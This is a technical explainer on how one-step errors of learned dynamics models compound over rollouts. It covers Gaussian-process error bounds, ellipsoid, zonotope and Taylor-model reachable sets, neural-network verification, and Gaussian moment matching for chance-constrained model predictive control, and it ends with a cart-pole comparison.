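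The median error hardly changed over those steps. When the connections were fixed, small perturbations injected into the rollout died out quickly. The growth factor is still informative, since a larger one was associated with faster error growth, and some rollouts diverged. On graphs where a few nodes have most of the connections, divergence occurred with all three random seeds. A controller that relied on the median error would have had no warning of this divergence.

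### When the model's error depends on the state

The calculations so far use one $\varepsilon$ for all states, but a GP's error bound $\beta\sigma$ is small near its training data and grows farther away. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that one-step errors affect later predictions most when a rollout moves beyond the training data.

The one-step error can grow along a trajectory in two ways. First, the plan may lead to unfamiliar states, so $\beta\sigma(\hat x_t, u_t)$ rises along the rollout. The controller can allow for this by using a different $\varepsilon$ at each step. The second way is through a feedback loop. As the error bound grows, the true state could be further from the predicted one, and so further from the data. The model's error at the true state may then exceed the bound at the predicted state.

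Let $L_\sigma$ be the fastest rate at which $\sigma$ can rise with distance. At a true state $e_t$ away from the predicted one, the error bound is at most $\beta\sigma(\hat x_t, u_t) + \beta L_\sigma e_t$. Putting this into the mirror version of the recursion, where $L$ belongs to the learned model, gives

$$e_{t+1} \le (L + \beta L_\sigma)\, e_t + \beta\sigma(\hat x_t, u_t).$$

Given a valid $\beta$, the controller can now compute every term from the model, but the growth factor has increased from $L$ to $L + \beta L_\sigma$. Song, Wang and Li's version avoids the extra term because it uses $\sigma$ only at the predicted states, but its $L$ must then come from a source outside the model, such as physics.

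The GP with a single recorded step gives a lower bound on $L_\sigma$. Its $\sigma$ rose from 0.10 at the recorded input to 0.87 at an input with a kernel value of 0.5. With a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale $\ell$, these inputs are about $1.18\,\ell$ apart, so $\sigma$ rises by about $0.65/\ell$ per unit of distance on average, and $L_\sigma$ is at least that large. For $\beta = 3$ and $\ell = 10$, $\beta L_\sigma$ is therefore at least about 0.2.

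Suppose it is 0.2, so that the growth factor rises from $L$ to $L + 0.2$, while $\beta\sigma$ stays at 0.02 along the rollout and the margin is 0.5. For a model with $L = 1.2$, the horizon drops from 9 steps to 7. The effect on a stable model is larger. With $L = 0.9$, the bound would have levelled off at 0.2, but it now keeps growing and stays within the margin for only 13 steps. This calculation is pessimistic once the bound is very wide, because $\sigma$ stops rising when it reaches its prior value, but by then the bound has usually exceeded the margin.

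The dependence on data also makes a fixed number of steps a poor measure of how far to trust a rollout. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of 100 networks on a fixed dataset and stop each rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in that dataset. In 21 of 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task.

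These horizons are far longer than the ones in the table, but Ni and colleagues use the rollouts to train a policy, which can tolerate some bad predictions. Their stopping rule doesn't bound the error of any particular rollout.

### Measurements of compounding error

The recursion suggests that the system's dynamics should matter more than the details of the model. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested this on linear systems with three state variables. They varied each system's pole, a number that determines whether a deviation dies out (below 1) or grows (above 1). For each pole, they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories and compared the networks' rollouts with 100 other trajectories.

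The pole had the strongest effect on error growth. In clearly stable systems, the error soon levelled off. It rose quickly as the pole approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot. More noise made the error larger but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 didn't speed up the growth either, provided that a norm of the system's matrix stayed within the same limit. Network size and the amount of training data had little effect.

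Lambert and colleagues note that, in most cases, the predictions are already useless for control by the time the error levels off. Each trajectory had its own random matrices, so a network could not learn the exact dynamics of any of them, and always predicting zero did about as well as the networks. The state of a stable system stays fairly close to zero, which limits how wrong any prediction near zero can be. The small effect of the training data may also be specific to this set-up, since more trajectories could not reveal the matrices of the next one.

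The experiments also used simulations of a cart with a pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor. In the main tests, the model received the actions recorded on the true trajectory. When a policy recomputed each action from the predicted state, the errors were about ten times as large. The recursion doesn't cover this case, because it assumes both trajectories receive the same actions. If the actions depend on the state, $L$ has to describe the dynamics and the policy together.

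Lambert and colleagues trained models on recordings from a real 27-gram quadrotor at two control frequencies, and the model trained at the lower frequency was clearly more accurate. They suggest that this is because sensor noise is smaller relative to the change in state when the time step is longer.

Suppose a controller with $L = 1.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ doubles its sampling rate, which lowers the growth factor per step to $\sqrt{1.2}$, or about 1.095. If $\varepsilon$ also halves, then by the horizon formula the controller can verify 19 of the shorter steps, about the same length of time as before. But if noise keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.02, it can verify only 13, equivalent to 6.5 of the original steps.

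In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the error comes from feeding predictions back into the model. They divide the rollout error at each step by the error the same model makes when it receives the true past states. For a network that directly predicts a quadrotor's state, this ratio passed 1 at around step 12 and reached about 2.4 at step 60, after three seconds of flight. For a model that predicts in a learned, compressed representation of the state, the ratio reached only about 1.4.

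The direct predictor's error also accelerated, growing by about 0.14 per step at around step 30 and about 0.23 per step by step 60. A growth factor above 1 would produce this pattern, but so would a one-step error that rises as the rollout drifts away from the data. The measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The ratio is a poor measure of accuracy, however. The direct predictor's ratio was a modest 2.4 partly because its predictions were poor even from true states, with an average position error of 8.8 metres. A model can also have a bounded error without being accurate. Ni and colleagues found that, for a simulated running robot, the predicted states exploded after about 10 steps unless the networks normalised their internal features. Normalisation prevented this by limiting how far the prediction could move in one step, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction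 moves in the right direction.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow on average like $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the leading Lyapunov exponent, even when the model is excellent. In the Lorenz system, a set of three equations derived from a model of convection, $\lambda$ is about 0.9, so an error grows tenfold roughly every 2.5 units of time. *Certified World Models* (2026) found that a learned model of this system reproduced the true growth rate. A small one-step error doesn't guarantee this, since a model with a relative squared error below 0.0001 per step can still have the wrong rate over many steps.

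*Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), which studies neural networks that simulate physical equations, points out that on chaotic dynamics a model's $L$ can't be lower than $e^{\lambda\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is the step length. Training the networks on multi-step rollouts increased their one-step error but reduced the rollout error within the training horizon. Such training could lower $L$ while raising $\varepsilon$, but it couldn't lower $L$ to 1.

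The error eventually stops growing if the system stays within a bounded region. In a test by Lambert and colleagues on the Lorenz system, whose state keeps switching between two regions, the error levelled off at a size comparable to the distance between them. At that point, the rollout no longer reliably predicts which region the state is in.

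## Carrying a set of possible states forward

The error recursion represents all uncertainty about the state with one number, the state's distance from the predicted path. Set propagation uses a shape instead. It starts with a set that contains the true state, computes a set containing every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats the calculation from there. By induction, each set contains the true state at its step, because the first set does and whenever one set does, the next does too.

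Each method uses one family of shapes and, at every step, encloses the set of successor states in a shape from that family. The enclosure adds states the system cannot reach, and the next step propagates them as if it could reach them.

### One step with an ellipsoid

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, developed an ellipsoid method for GP models, which Koller and colleagues extended in the 2019 paper with the cart. An ellipsoid with centre $c$ and shape matrix $Q$ is the set

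$$\mathcal{E}(c,Q) = \{x : (x-c)^\top Q^{-1}(x-c) \le 1\}.$$

The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $Q$. For example, if $Q = \mathrm{diag}(0.01, 0.04)$, the half-axes have lengths 0.1 and 0.2.

Suppose the state lies somewhere in $\mathcal{R}_t = \mathcal{E}(c,Q)$ and the controller applies the action $u$. As before, $h$ is the known physics, $g$ is the unknown part, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from a GP fitted to $g$. The calculation begins by linearising the dynamics at the centre, $\bar z = (c,u)$:

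$$f(x,u) \approx h(\bar z) + \mu(\bar z) + A(x-c).$$

The matrix $A$ contains the partial derivatives of $h$ with respect to the state. This approximation treats $g$ as constant and equal to the GP's prediction at the centre. A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so the linear part produces exactly $\mathcal{E}(h(\bar z)+\mu(\bar z),\, AQA^\top)$.

The next operation puts a box around everything the approximation leaves out. Let $r$ be the largest distance between the centre of $\mathcal{R}_t$ and any other point in it. In the $j$-th entry of the state, the error is at most

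$$b_j = \beta\sigma_j(\bar z) + L_g\, r + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\nabla h,j}\, r^2.$$

The first term is the one-step bound at the centre. The second allows for $g$ varying across the ellipsoid, and $L_g$ is the fastest rate at which $g$ can change. The third is the linearisation remainder, which depends on how quickly the slopes of $h$ change, $L_{\nabla h,j}$.

A box is hard to combine with an ellipsoid, so the method encloses the box in a second ellipsoid. If the state has $p$ entries, the ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}(0,\, p\,\mathrm{diag}(b_1^2,\dots,b_p^2))$ contains the box. At a corner of the box, each entry contributes $b_j^2/(p\,b_j^2) = 1/p$ to the sum in the definition, so the total is 1 and the corner lies on the ellipsoid's surface.

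Both papers misprint this formula, giving the shape matrix as $\sqrt{p}\,\mathrm{diag}(b)$, which would make the result depend on the units. In two dimensions, with half-widths of 0.1, the printed ellipsoid extends about 2.7 times as far as necessary. With half-widths of 2, it doesn't reach the sides of the box. The papers also equate $r$ with the largest eigenvalue of $Q^{-1}$, although their general formula gives the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $Q$. For the ellipsoid with half-axes 0.1 and 0.2, the printed version gives 100 instead of the correct value, 0.2.

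The last operation adds the two ellipsoids. Their Minkowski sum, written $\oplus$, is the set of all points obtained by adding a point of one to a point of the other. It contains every possible next state, but it isn't generally an ellipsoid. For any number $s > 0$, however,

$$\mathcal{E}(c_1,Q_1)\oplus\mathcal{E}(c_2,Q_2) \subset \mathcal{E}\left(c_1+c_2,\ (1+s^{-1})Q_1+(1+s)Q_2\right).$$

Koller and colleagues choose $s = \sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(Q_1)/\mathrm{tr}(Q_2)}$, which minimises the trace of the new shape matrix, and hence the sum of the ellipsoid's squared half-axes. The resulting ellipsoid is $\mathcal{R}_{t+1}$, and the calculation repeats from its centre. When the current state is known exactly, $Q$ and $r$ start at zero, and $\mathcal{R}_1$ is the ellipsoid around the box with half-widths $\beta\sigma_j$.

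For example, if a two-dimensional state starts in a circle of radius 0.1 and the linear part multiplies the first coordinate by 1.2 and the second by 0.8, the mapped ellipsoid has half-axes 0.12 and 0.08. If the error box has half-widths of 0.02, then $\mathrm{tr}(Q_1) = 0.0208$ and $\mathrm{tr}(Q_2) = 0.0016$, so $s$ is about 3.6. The new half-axes are 0.149 and 0.109, whereas the exact sum of the mapped ellipsoid and the box extends 0.14 and 0.10 along the two axes. The enclosing ellipsoids therefore overestimate these extents by 6% and 9% after one step.

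### Linearising the learned part as well

The 2019 paper includes a second version that linearises the GP mean too. The slopes $A_\mu$ of the mean join those of the physics, so the linear part is $A + A_\mu$, and the half-widths of the box become

$$b_j = \beta\left(\sigma_j(\bar z) + L_\sigma r\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\nabla h,j} + L_{\nabla\mu,j}\right) r^2.$$

This helps when the learned part counteracts the known one. Suppose the known physics multiplies deviations by 1.2 and the GP has learned a friction term with a slope of −0.3. The first version ignores the sign of that slope and adds at least 0.3 through $L_g$, so the growth factor is at least 1.5. The second version adds the slopes to get 0.9, then adds $\beta L_\sigma$. If $\beta L_\sigma$ is 0.2, as in the earlier example, the growth factor is 1.1. The second version also needs constants only for $h$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$,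 which are available to the controller, whereas $L_g$ is a constant for an unknown function.

### The test against a safety limit

If the constraint set has flat sides, each side is a linear inequality $a^\top x \le d$. The ellipsoid satisfies it exactly when

$$a^\top c + \sqrt{a^\top Q\, a} \le d.$$

When $a$ has length 1, the square root is the distance the ellipsoid extends beyond its centre in the direction of the limit. For the end of the cart's rail, $a$ selects the position and $d = 3$. An ellipsoid centred at 2.7 whose position entry in $Q$ is 0.04 reaches 2.9, so it passes. If the entry is 0.16, the ellipsoid reaches 3.1 and the controller rejects the plan.

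The cart needs four of these tests per step, two for position and two for the pole's angle. They take little enough computation to serve as constraints in the optimisation, and they add no further looseness.

### A scalar example

With a single state variable, every box and every ellipsoid is an interval, and half-widths simply add up. The recursion is then easy to follow by hand. Suppose the known physics has a slope of 1.1 along the plan, $L_g = 0.1$, $\beta\sigma = 0.02$ at every centre, and $L_{\nabla h} = 1$. The half-width follows

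$$r_{t+1} = 1.2\,r_t + 0.02 + 0.5\,r_t^2.$$

From $r_0 = 0$, $r_k$ grows to 0.020, 0.044, 0.074, 0.112, 0.160, 0.225, 0.315, 0.448 and 0.658 over steps 1 to 9. If the centres stay 0.5 away from the nearest limit, the controller can verify 8 steps.

Without the quadratic term, the same numbers gave a horizon of 9 steps. The term makes little difference while the interval is narrow, but by step 15 the half-width exceeds 3,000, compared with 1.4 for the linear recursion. The quadratic term also slightly reduces the benefit of a better model. Halving $\beta\sigma$ to 0.01 extends the horizon to 11 steps, compared with 13 without the term.

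The quadratic term can make the half-width grow without bound even when the linear recursion is stable. With a factor of 0.9 in place of 1.2, the linear recursion levelled off at 0.2. With the quadratic term, the recursion has no fixed point, so the half-width keeps growing and passes 0.5 at step 21. If more data reduce $\beta\sigma$ to 0.005, the half-width never exceeds 0.1, however long the plan. For a stable system, then, a modest improvement in the model can remove the limit on the horizon.

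### When the ellipsoids contain the true trajectory

By the containment theorem in the 2018 paper, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true state lies in $\mathcal{R}_t$ at all steps jointly. Because the GP bound is uniform, $\delta$ doesn't grow with the horizon.

The theorem requires the initial set to contain the true state, so the set may need to be an ellipsoid around the measurement if the sensors are noisy. It also requires that $\beta$ and the Lipschitz constants be valid, and that the system be deterministic apart from what the controller doesn't know about $g$. A disturbance with a known maximum size could be added to the box's half-width, but normally distributed gusts have no maximum, so no box is certain to contain them.

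Every ellipsoid must also stay inside $\mathcal{X}$, and every action within its own limits. The GP bound only has to hold for allowed states and actions, so once part of an ellipsoid lies outside $\mathcal{X}$, the theorem no longer covers the steps that follow. This does not weaken a safety check, since the controller rejects the plan at that point anyway. However, the later ellipsoids of a rejected plan cannot be used to judge how badly the plan would have gone.

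The 2019 version makes the weaker assumption that, each time the model is updated, the error bound holds jointly for a fixed number of inputs rather than for all inputs at once. The guarantee for a plan then covers that number of steps.

### Why the sets grow too large

The Lipschitz constants are global, so they must hold even at the worst point in the allowed region. Gravity's pull on the pole varies with the sine of its angle. The curvature of the sine is at most 0.1 within 0.1 radians of upright, but it reaches 1 at 90 degrees, which the limits still allow. Using a global constant therefore makes this part of the quadratic term ten times larger than necessary while the pole is nearly upright.

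The single distance $r$ has a similar effect because it treats all directions alike. The cart's physics is the same everywhere on the rail, so uncertainty about its position causes no linearisation error in $h$. But if an ellipsoid has a half-axis of 0.5 in position and 0.01 in everything else, the quadratic term uses 0.5, which makes it 2,500 times as large as it would be with 0.01.

The enclosing shapes add to this at every step. The ellipsoid around a box extends $\sqrt{p}$ times as far along each axis as the box, a factor of 2 for the cart's four state variables. Enclosing the sum then adds a little more.

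The remaining source of looseness would persist even with perfect shapes and constants. At each step, the recursion allows for the worst function $g$ that fits the error bound. This function may change from step to step, even though the real $g$ is fixed but unknown. Prajapat and colleagues attribute much of the conservatism to this mismatch and argue that it is inherent in sequential propagation.

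In the system $x_{t+1} = -x_t + g$, let $g$ be an unknown constant between −0.02 and 0.02. Starting from zero, the state alternates between $g$ and 0, so it stays within 0.02 of zero. Set propagation, however, adds 0.02 to the half-width at every step and reaches 1.0 after 50 steps. The state could get that far only if $g$ changed sign at every step, but $g$ is constant.

The independent worst cases keep the method sound because the sets cover any pattern of errors, including the true one. But in the car simulation by Prajapat and colleagues, ellipsoids from this recursion became too large to compute beyond 14 steps. *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC* (2024) concludes that existing approximations of the reachable set for GP models either don't ensure safety or are too conservative to be useful in practice.

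In the scalar example, we can fix this by treating $g$ as a second state variable that never changes and propagating the pair $(x, g)$. The dynamics of the pair are linear, an ellipsoid or a similar shape can represent the dependence between $x$ and $g$, and the two contributions cancel as they should. The same method works for an unknown mass or friction coefficient, though the dynamics may then become nonlinear. A GP is harder to handle because the unknown is a whole function, which no short list of extra variables can describe.

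### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

Other shapes lose accuracy in different places. A box, which is an interval in each coordinate, is the simplest shape, but it can't represent any link between state variables. Suppose the dynamics rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees per step. After eight steps, the set is back where it started. But the smallest axis-aligned box around a square turned by 45 degrees is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the square, so enclosing the result in a new box at each step makes the box 16 times as wide after eight steps. An ellipsoid would rotate with the dynamics without growing.

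A zonotope is the set of points reached by adding vectors, called generators, to a centre, with each generator multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. A parallelogram is a zonotope with two generators. Applying a linear map to a zonotope means applying it to the centre and each generator. Adding two zonotopes means adding their centres and pooling their generators. Both operations are exact, but the list of generators gets longer at every step, and shortening it requires replacing the zonotope with one that encloses it.

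A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in some initial variables, plus an interval that contains the remaining error. The polynomial can represent curved sets and preserve the links between state variables over many steps.

| Shape | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Over-approximates | Exact | Loses all links between state variables |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Over-approximates | Grows at every addition |
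| Zonotope | Exact | Exact | Needs more generators at every step |
| Taylor model | Exact for the polynomial part | Exact for the polynomial part | Many polynomial terms; the error interval can grow quickly |

The shape used to represent the states can greatly affect how large the computed sets become. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) compared linear Taylor models with an interval-based tool by propagating 128 random initial sets through a quadrotor's equations over a horizon of 10. The interval tool was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger, and in up to 95% of cases they overflowed to an infinite volume. Splitting each initial set into 64 pieces did not solve the problem.

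Taylor models have their own weakness, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) analyse in detail in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. A Taylor polynomial matches a function at one point, the centre of the set. For some functions, it stops being a good approximation beyond a certain distance from that point, however many terms it has. One such function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that many neural networks and controllers use as a soft switch. Around the midpoint of the standard sigmoid, this distance is $\pi$, and it decreases in inverse proportion to the curve's steepness.

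A degree-10 Taylor polynomial approximates the sigmoid between −4 and 4 with an error of up to 3.46, even though the sigmoid only takes values between 0 and 1. At degree 64, the maximum error is more than a million. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which they fit to the whole interval, and the error at degree 10 is at most 0.00044.

They tested both kinds of polynomial in otherwise identical pipelines, using polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation of zonotopes. One test system was an oscillator whose damping changes through a sigmoid. The Taylor set was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev set at step 17, 7.8 times as large at step 20, and about 30 times as large at step 21. The Taylor calculation broke down at step 22. The growth resembles that of the scalar recursion, where a set that is slightly too wide produces a larger remainder, which widens the set further.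 The Chebyshev set stayed close to simulated trajectories for all 100 steps.

Xie and Alanwar chose an initial set that was too large for one method and small enough for the other, so this comparison shows the difference at its most extreme. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials could handle initial sets 9–22% wider than Taylor polynomials could on this kind of oscillator and a similar one with a different damping formula. The advantage reached 67% with a neural network controller, but there was none for polynomial dynamics. In their test of safety verdicts, interval arithmetic couldn't prove any of the specifications, although simulations indicated that every system was safe.

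Their certificates apply to a discrete-time map. They point out that for a machine that moves continuously, a complete proof also needs to cover numerical integration error and the times between steps. A cart could pass the end of its rail and return between two samples, and sets computed only at the sampling times would miss it.

### Reachable sets for neural network dynamics

A GP supplies its own error bound, whereas set propagation through a neural network starts with a different problem: finding out what outputs the network can produce for a whole set of inputs. CROWN, a widely used method for this, computes two linear functions that bound the network's output from below and above,

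$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \le \hat f(x) \le \overline{W}x + \overline{b} \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in a given box.}$$

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for a tool from the same family, explains how to bound one step of a controlled system in this way and repeat the process over many steps to get a tube of reachable states.

If each step returns only a box, the links between state variables are lost, as in the rotation example. Shen and Chou avoid this by requiring both linear bounds to have the same slope. The bounds then form a linear Taylor model, which can be used directly as the input to the next step. On a random network with three hidden layers, their method was about 100 times as fast as running CROWN jointly over all the time steps, and its sets were only slightly larger.

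They also tested a simulated swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the certified sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. Samples always miss part of the true reachable set, so the real excess is probably smaller than 37%. The calculation took 0.2 seconds.

For a learned discrete-time model of one quadrotor, the median volume of the certified sets was 1.32 times the sampled volume at the training horizon and 1.89 times at a horizon five times as long. Ellipsoids have done far worse with GP models, but the comparison is unfair because the two kinds of set cover different things.

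Continuous-time simulation with a neural controller was much harder. At the longest horizon the median ratio was 18.6, even excluding the 42% of trajectories whose sets became infinite. Splitting each initial set into eight pieces lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%. Splitting works well when remainders are quadratic, because halving a set's width cuts its remainder to a quarter.

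All of these sets start from uncertainty about the initial state and are then computed as if the network were the true system. Shen and Chou state that the planner's guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics", so those guarantees, like the bounds of Wicker and colleagues, may not hold for the real machine.

These sets leave out the model's error, which can matter much more than the uncertainty they include. Suppose a one-dimensional model multiplies distances between states by 1.2 at each step, and the initial state is known to within 0.01. After 10 steps, the model's reachable set has a half-width of 0.06. If the model's one-step error can be as large as 0.02, the real state could be up to 0.58 from the predicted one, so even the model's exact reachable set would cover only about a tenth of the possible range.

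To cover the real system, each step has to add a set that bounds the model's error,

$$\mathcal{R}_{t+1} \supseteq \hat f(\mathcal{R}_t, u_t) \oplus \mathcal{D}_t,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_t$ has to contain the difference between the true and predicted next states for every state in $\mathcal{R}_t$. The ellipsoid method does this with its $\beta\sigma$ and Lipschitz terms. No comparable theorem exists for an ordinary neural network, and Shen and Chou suggest adding error bounds calibrated on data. With such a term, the quadrotor's sets would grow faster than the reported ratios indicate, and the problem of a fresh worst-case error at every step would return.

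Shen and Chou also train models to be easier to verify, by adding a penalty for large reachable sets to the usual prediction loss. This makes the sets much smaller and the predictions only slightly worse. The risk is that a model can also reduce the penalty by damping deviations more than the real system does. In the extreme case, its reachable set would be a single point, like that of the earlier model that predicts an upright pole from any starting angle. The prediction loss penalizes this only where there are data.

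Shen and Chou report encouraging results. When they simulated the true dynamics from sampled initial states, the trajectories closely matched the certified regions. In simulated tasks with large disturbances, planning with certified models and reachable sets succeeded more often than ordinary planning, especially for the quadrotor. On a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped object, the planner ran at about 10 updates per second, though they describe that evaluation as qualitative.

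## Gaussian approximations and the assumption that steps are independent

A set that must contain every possible state gives an unlikely state as much weight as a likely one. Many controllers instead propagate a probability distribution and approximate it at every step by a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which needs only a mean and a covariance. This takes little computation and usually gives much narrower safety margins than set propagation. However, the margins are narrower partly because the method treats the model's errors at different steps as independent, which is wrong for a learned model.

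### Why the distribution has no closed form after two steps

Suppose the state has one variable and the model is a GP under its Bayesian reading. The mean prediction $\hat f$ is the known physics plus the GP mean. The controller knows the current state $x_0$, so the model gives a normal distribution for $x_1$. To get the distribution of $x_2$, the controller has to average over all the values $x_1$ might take:

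$$p(x_2) = \int \mathcal{N}\left(x_2;\ \hat f(x_1,u_1),\ \sigma^2(x_1,u_1)\right) p(x_1)\, dx_1.$$

If $\hat f$ were a straight line and $\sigma$ were constant, the distribution of $x_2$ would again be normal. But the GP mean is a weighted sum of kernel functions, and it appears inside the exponential of the normal density, so the integral generally has no closed form. The distribution of $x_2$ may be skewed or have two peaks, and the third step has to start from that distribution.

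The mean and variance are easier to approximate. By the laws of total expectation and total variance,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2] = \mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_1,u_1)], \qquad \mathrm{Var}[x_2] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(x_1,u_1)] + \mathrm{Var}[\hat f(x_1,u_1)].$$

The term with $\sigma^2$ is the model's uncertainty, averaged over the possible inputs. The other term is the spread already in $x_1$, stretched or shrunk by the dynamics. The two standard methods, linearisation and moment matching, both compute a mean and a variance at each step and replace the true distribution with a normal one.

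### Linearisation

Girard, Rasmussen and Murray-Smith (2002), in *Gaussian Process priors with Uncertain Inputs*, replaced the mean prediction with its tangent at the centre of the input distribution. Let $m_t$ and $S_t$ be the mean and covariance of the state at step $t$, let $A_t$ contain the slopes of $\hat f$ at $m_t$, and let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix of the GP variances $\sigma_j^2$. The version common in MPC is

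$$m_{t+1} = \hat f(m_t, u_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = A_t S_t A_t^\top + \Sigma(m_t, u_t).$$

If the system also has random disturbances, their covariance is added to the sum. Girard and colleagues also include a term for the curvature of $\sigma^2$, which controllers often omit to save time.

The means $m_t$ are the rollout of the mean prediction, and the recursion adds a spread around it. Girard and colleagues compare this with a simpler method, which feeds back only the mean and uses $\sigma$ at each predicted state as the error bar. They note that this makes the uncertainty unrealistically small. Suppose the dynamics multiply deviations by 1.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.01 everywhere. At step 10, the simpler method still gives a standard deviation of 0.01, while the recursion $s_{t+1}^2 = 1.44\,s_t^2 + 0.0001$ gives 0.092.

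With $\beta = 2$, the one-step bound in this example is 0.02, the same as in the earlier calculation of verifiable horizons. The worst-case error in that calculation reached 0.52 at step 10, while two standard deviations here come to 0.18. With a margin of 0.5, the controller can apparently verify 15 steps instead of 9. The bound grows more slowly here because the recursion adds variances, which is correct for independent errors because they partly cancel.

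The covariance matrix can also represent correlations between state variables, provided the controller keeps its off-diagonal entries. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the linearised recursion for batch processes but treats the predicted state variables as independent. Suppose a cart's next position is its position plus its velocity, and both have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the next position is 0.2 if the two errors are always equal, and 0 if they always cancel. Assuming independence gives 0.14 in both cases.

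### Moment matching

Linearising a curved function is inaccurate when the state is widely spread. For a pole of length 1, the height of the tip is the cosine of the pole's angle. Suppose the angle has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 radians. The cosine is flat at zero, so linearisation predicts a height of exactly 1 with no uncertainty. The true mean is 0.88 and the true standard deviation is 0.16. Linearisation can also overestimate the uncertainty. The tip's sideways displacement is the sine of the angle, and linearisation gives it a standard deviation of 0.5, when the true value is 0.44.

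Moment matching computes the mean and variance exactly. With a squared-exponential kernel and a normally distributed input, the integrals contain only products of Gaussian-shaped functions, so they have closed forms. Scampicchio and colleagues list closed forms for some other kernels, including polynomial and periodic ones.

The best-known method that uses moment matching is PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), from 2011. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes it in detail. PILCO fits a GP to recorded data, predicts the state distribution under a control policy, and computes the expected cost. These formulas are differentiable, so PILCO can adjust the policy's parameters by following the gradient. It then runs the improved policy on the machine and adds the new recordings to its data.

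Moment matching is exact for one step from a normally distributed input, but it can fail badly over several steps because it replaces the true distribution with a normal one after each step. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-dimensional system in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes* (2019). A state between −1 and 1 moves to its fourth power with the original sign, so it quickly approaches zero. Any other state stays where it is.

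Suppose the initial state has mean 0 and variance 0.6. About 20% of trajectories then start outside the range from −1 to 1 and stay there. After one step, the true distribution has a tall peak at zero and separate tails beyond −1 and 1. A normal curve with the same variance has only about 13% of its probability outside the range, so the approximation moves the rest of the 20% inside, where the next step shrinks it towards zero. After a few steps approximated this way, the predicted variance is close to zero, although a fifth of the trajectories are still outside the range.

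A normal distribution can't represent a distribution with two peaks, which is one reason *Model-Based Policy Search Using Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation with Real Systems Application* (2021) replaced PILCO's moment matching with simulated particles. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) still uses moment matching, merging the predictions of an ensemble of networks into a single normal distribution at each step.

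### From a chance constraint to a margin

A chance constraint requires the state to satisfy a limit with at least a given probability. If the state is normally distributed with mean $m_t$ and covariance $S_t$, the limit $a^\top x \le d$ holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ exactly when

$$a^\top m_t + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{a^\top S_t\, a} \le d.$$

A standard normal variable stays below $z_{1-\delta}$ with probability $1-\delta$. This value is 1.64 for $\delta = 0.05$, 2.33 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 3.09 for $\delta = 0.001$. The test has the same form as the one for ellipsoids, except that the ellipsoid test needs no multiplier because the ellipsoid's size already includes $\beta$. If the cart's predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.1, limiting the risk to 1% requires a margin of 0.23, so the mean may go no further than 2.77 on a rail that ends at 3.0.

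This covers one step. By Boole's inequality, limiting the risk at each step to 0.0002 keeps the joint risk over 50 steps within 1%. This raises the multiplier to 3.54 and the margin to 0.35, which seems a small increase for a joint guarantee.

But this small increase depends on the tails of the normal distribution, where the approximation is least reliable. Cantelli's inequality gives a multiplier of $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$, which works for any distribution with the same mean and variance. The multiplier is almost 10 for a risk of 1% and about 71 for a risk of 0.0002. In the 50-step example, the margin would be 7.1, more than half the length of the cart's rail. Even an exact mean and variance therefore justify much less confidence than the normal formula implies.

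### The cart-pole comparison

The baseline that failed in the cart-pole experiment of Koller and colleagues, called cautious MPC, enforced its limits through approximate chance constraints of this kind. The full comparison also includes the cost, which is the accumulated squared distance to the goal in the final episode, averaged over successful runs:

| Performance horizon | Cautious MPC: failures | Cautious MPC: cost | Set-based: failures | Set-based: cost |
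|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0% | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0% | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0% | 163 |

At the two shorter horizons, the set-based controller avoided crashes but made poor progress towards the goal. At a horizon of 15, its cost was only 7% higher than that of the baseline's successful runs.

Each setting had six repetitions of eight episodes, so the baseline crashed in 42, 5 and 9 of 48 runs. Zero crashes in 48 runs is good evidence of a low failure rate, but not of a rate near zero. If the true rate were 6%, 48 independent runs would still all succeed about 5% of the time. The evidence is probably weaker than that because the episodes within a repetition weren't independent. Each used a model learned from the earlier ones.

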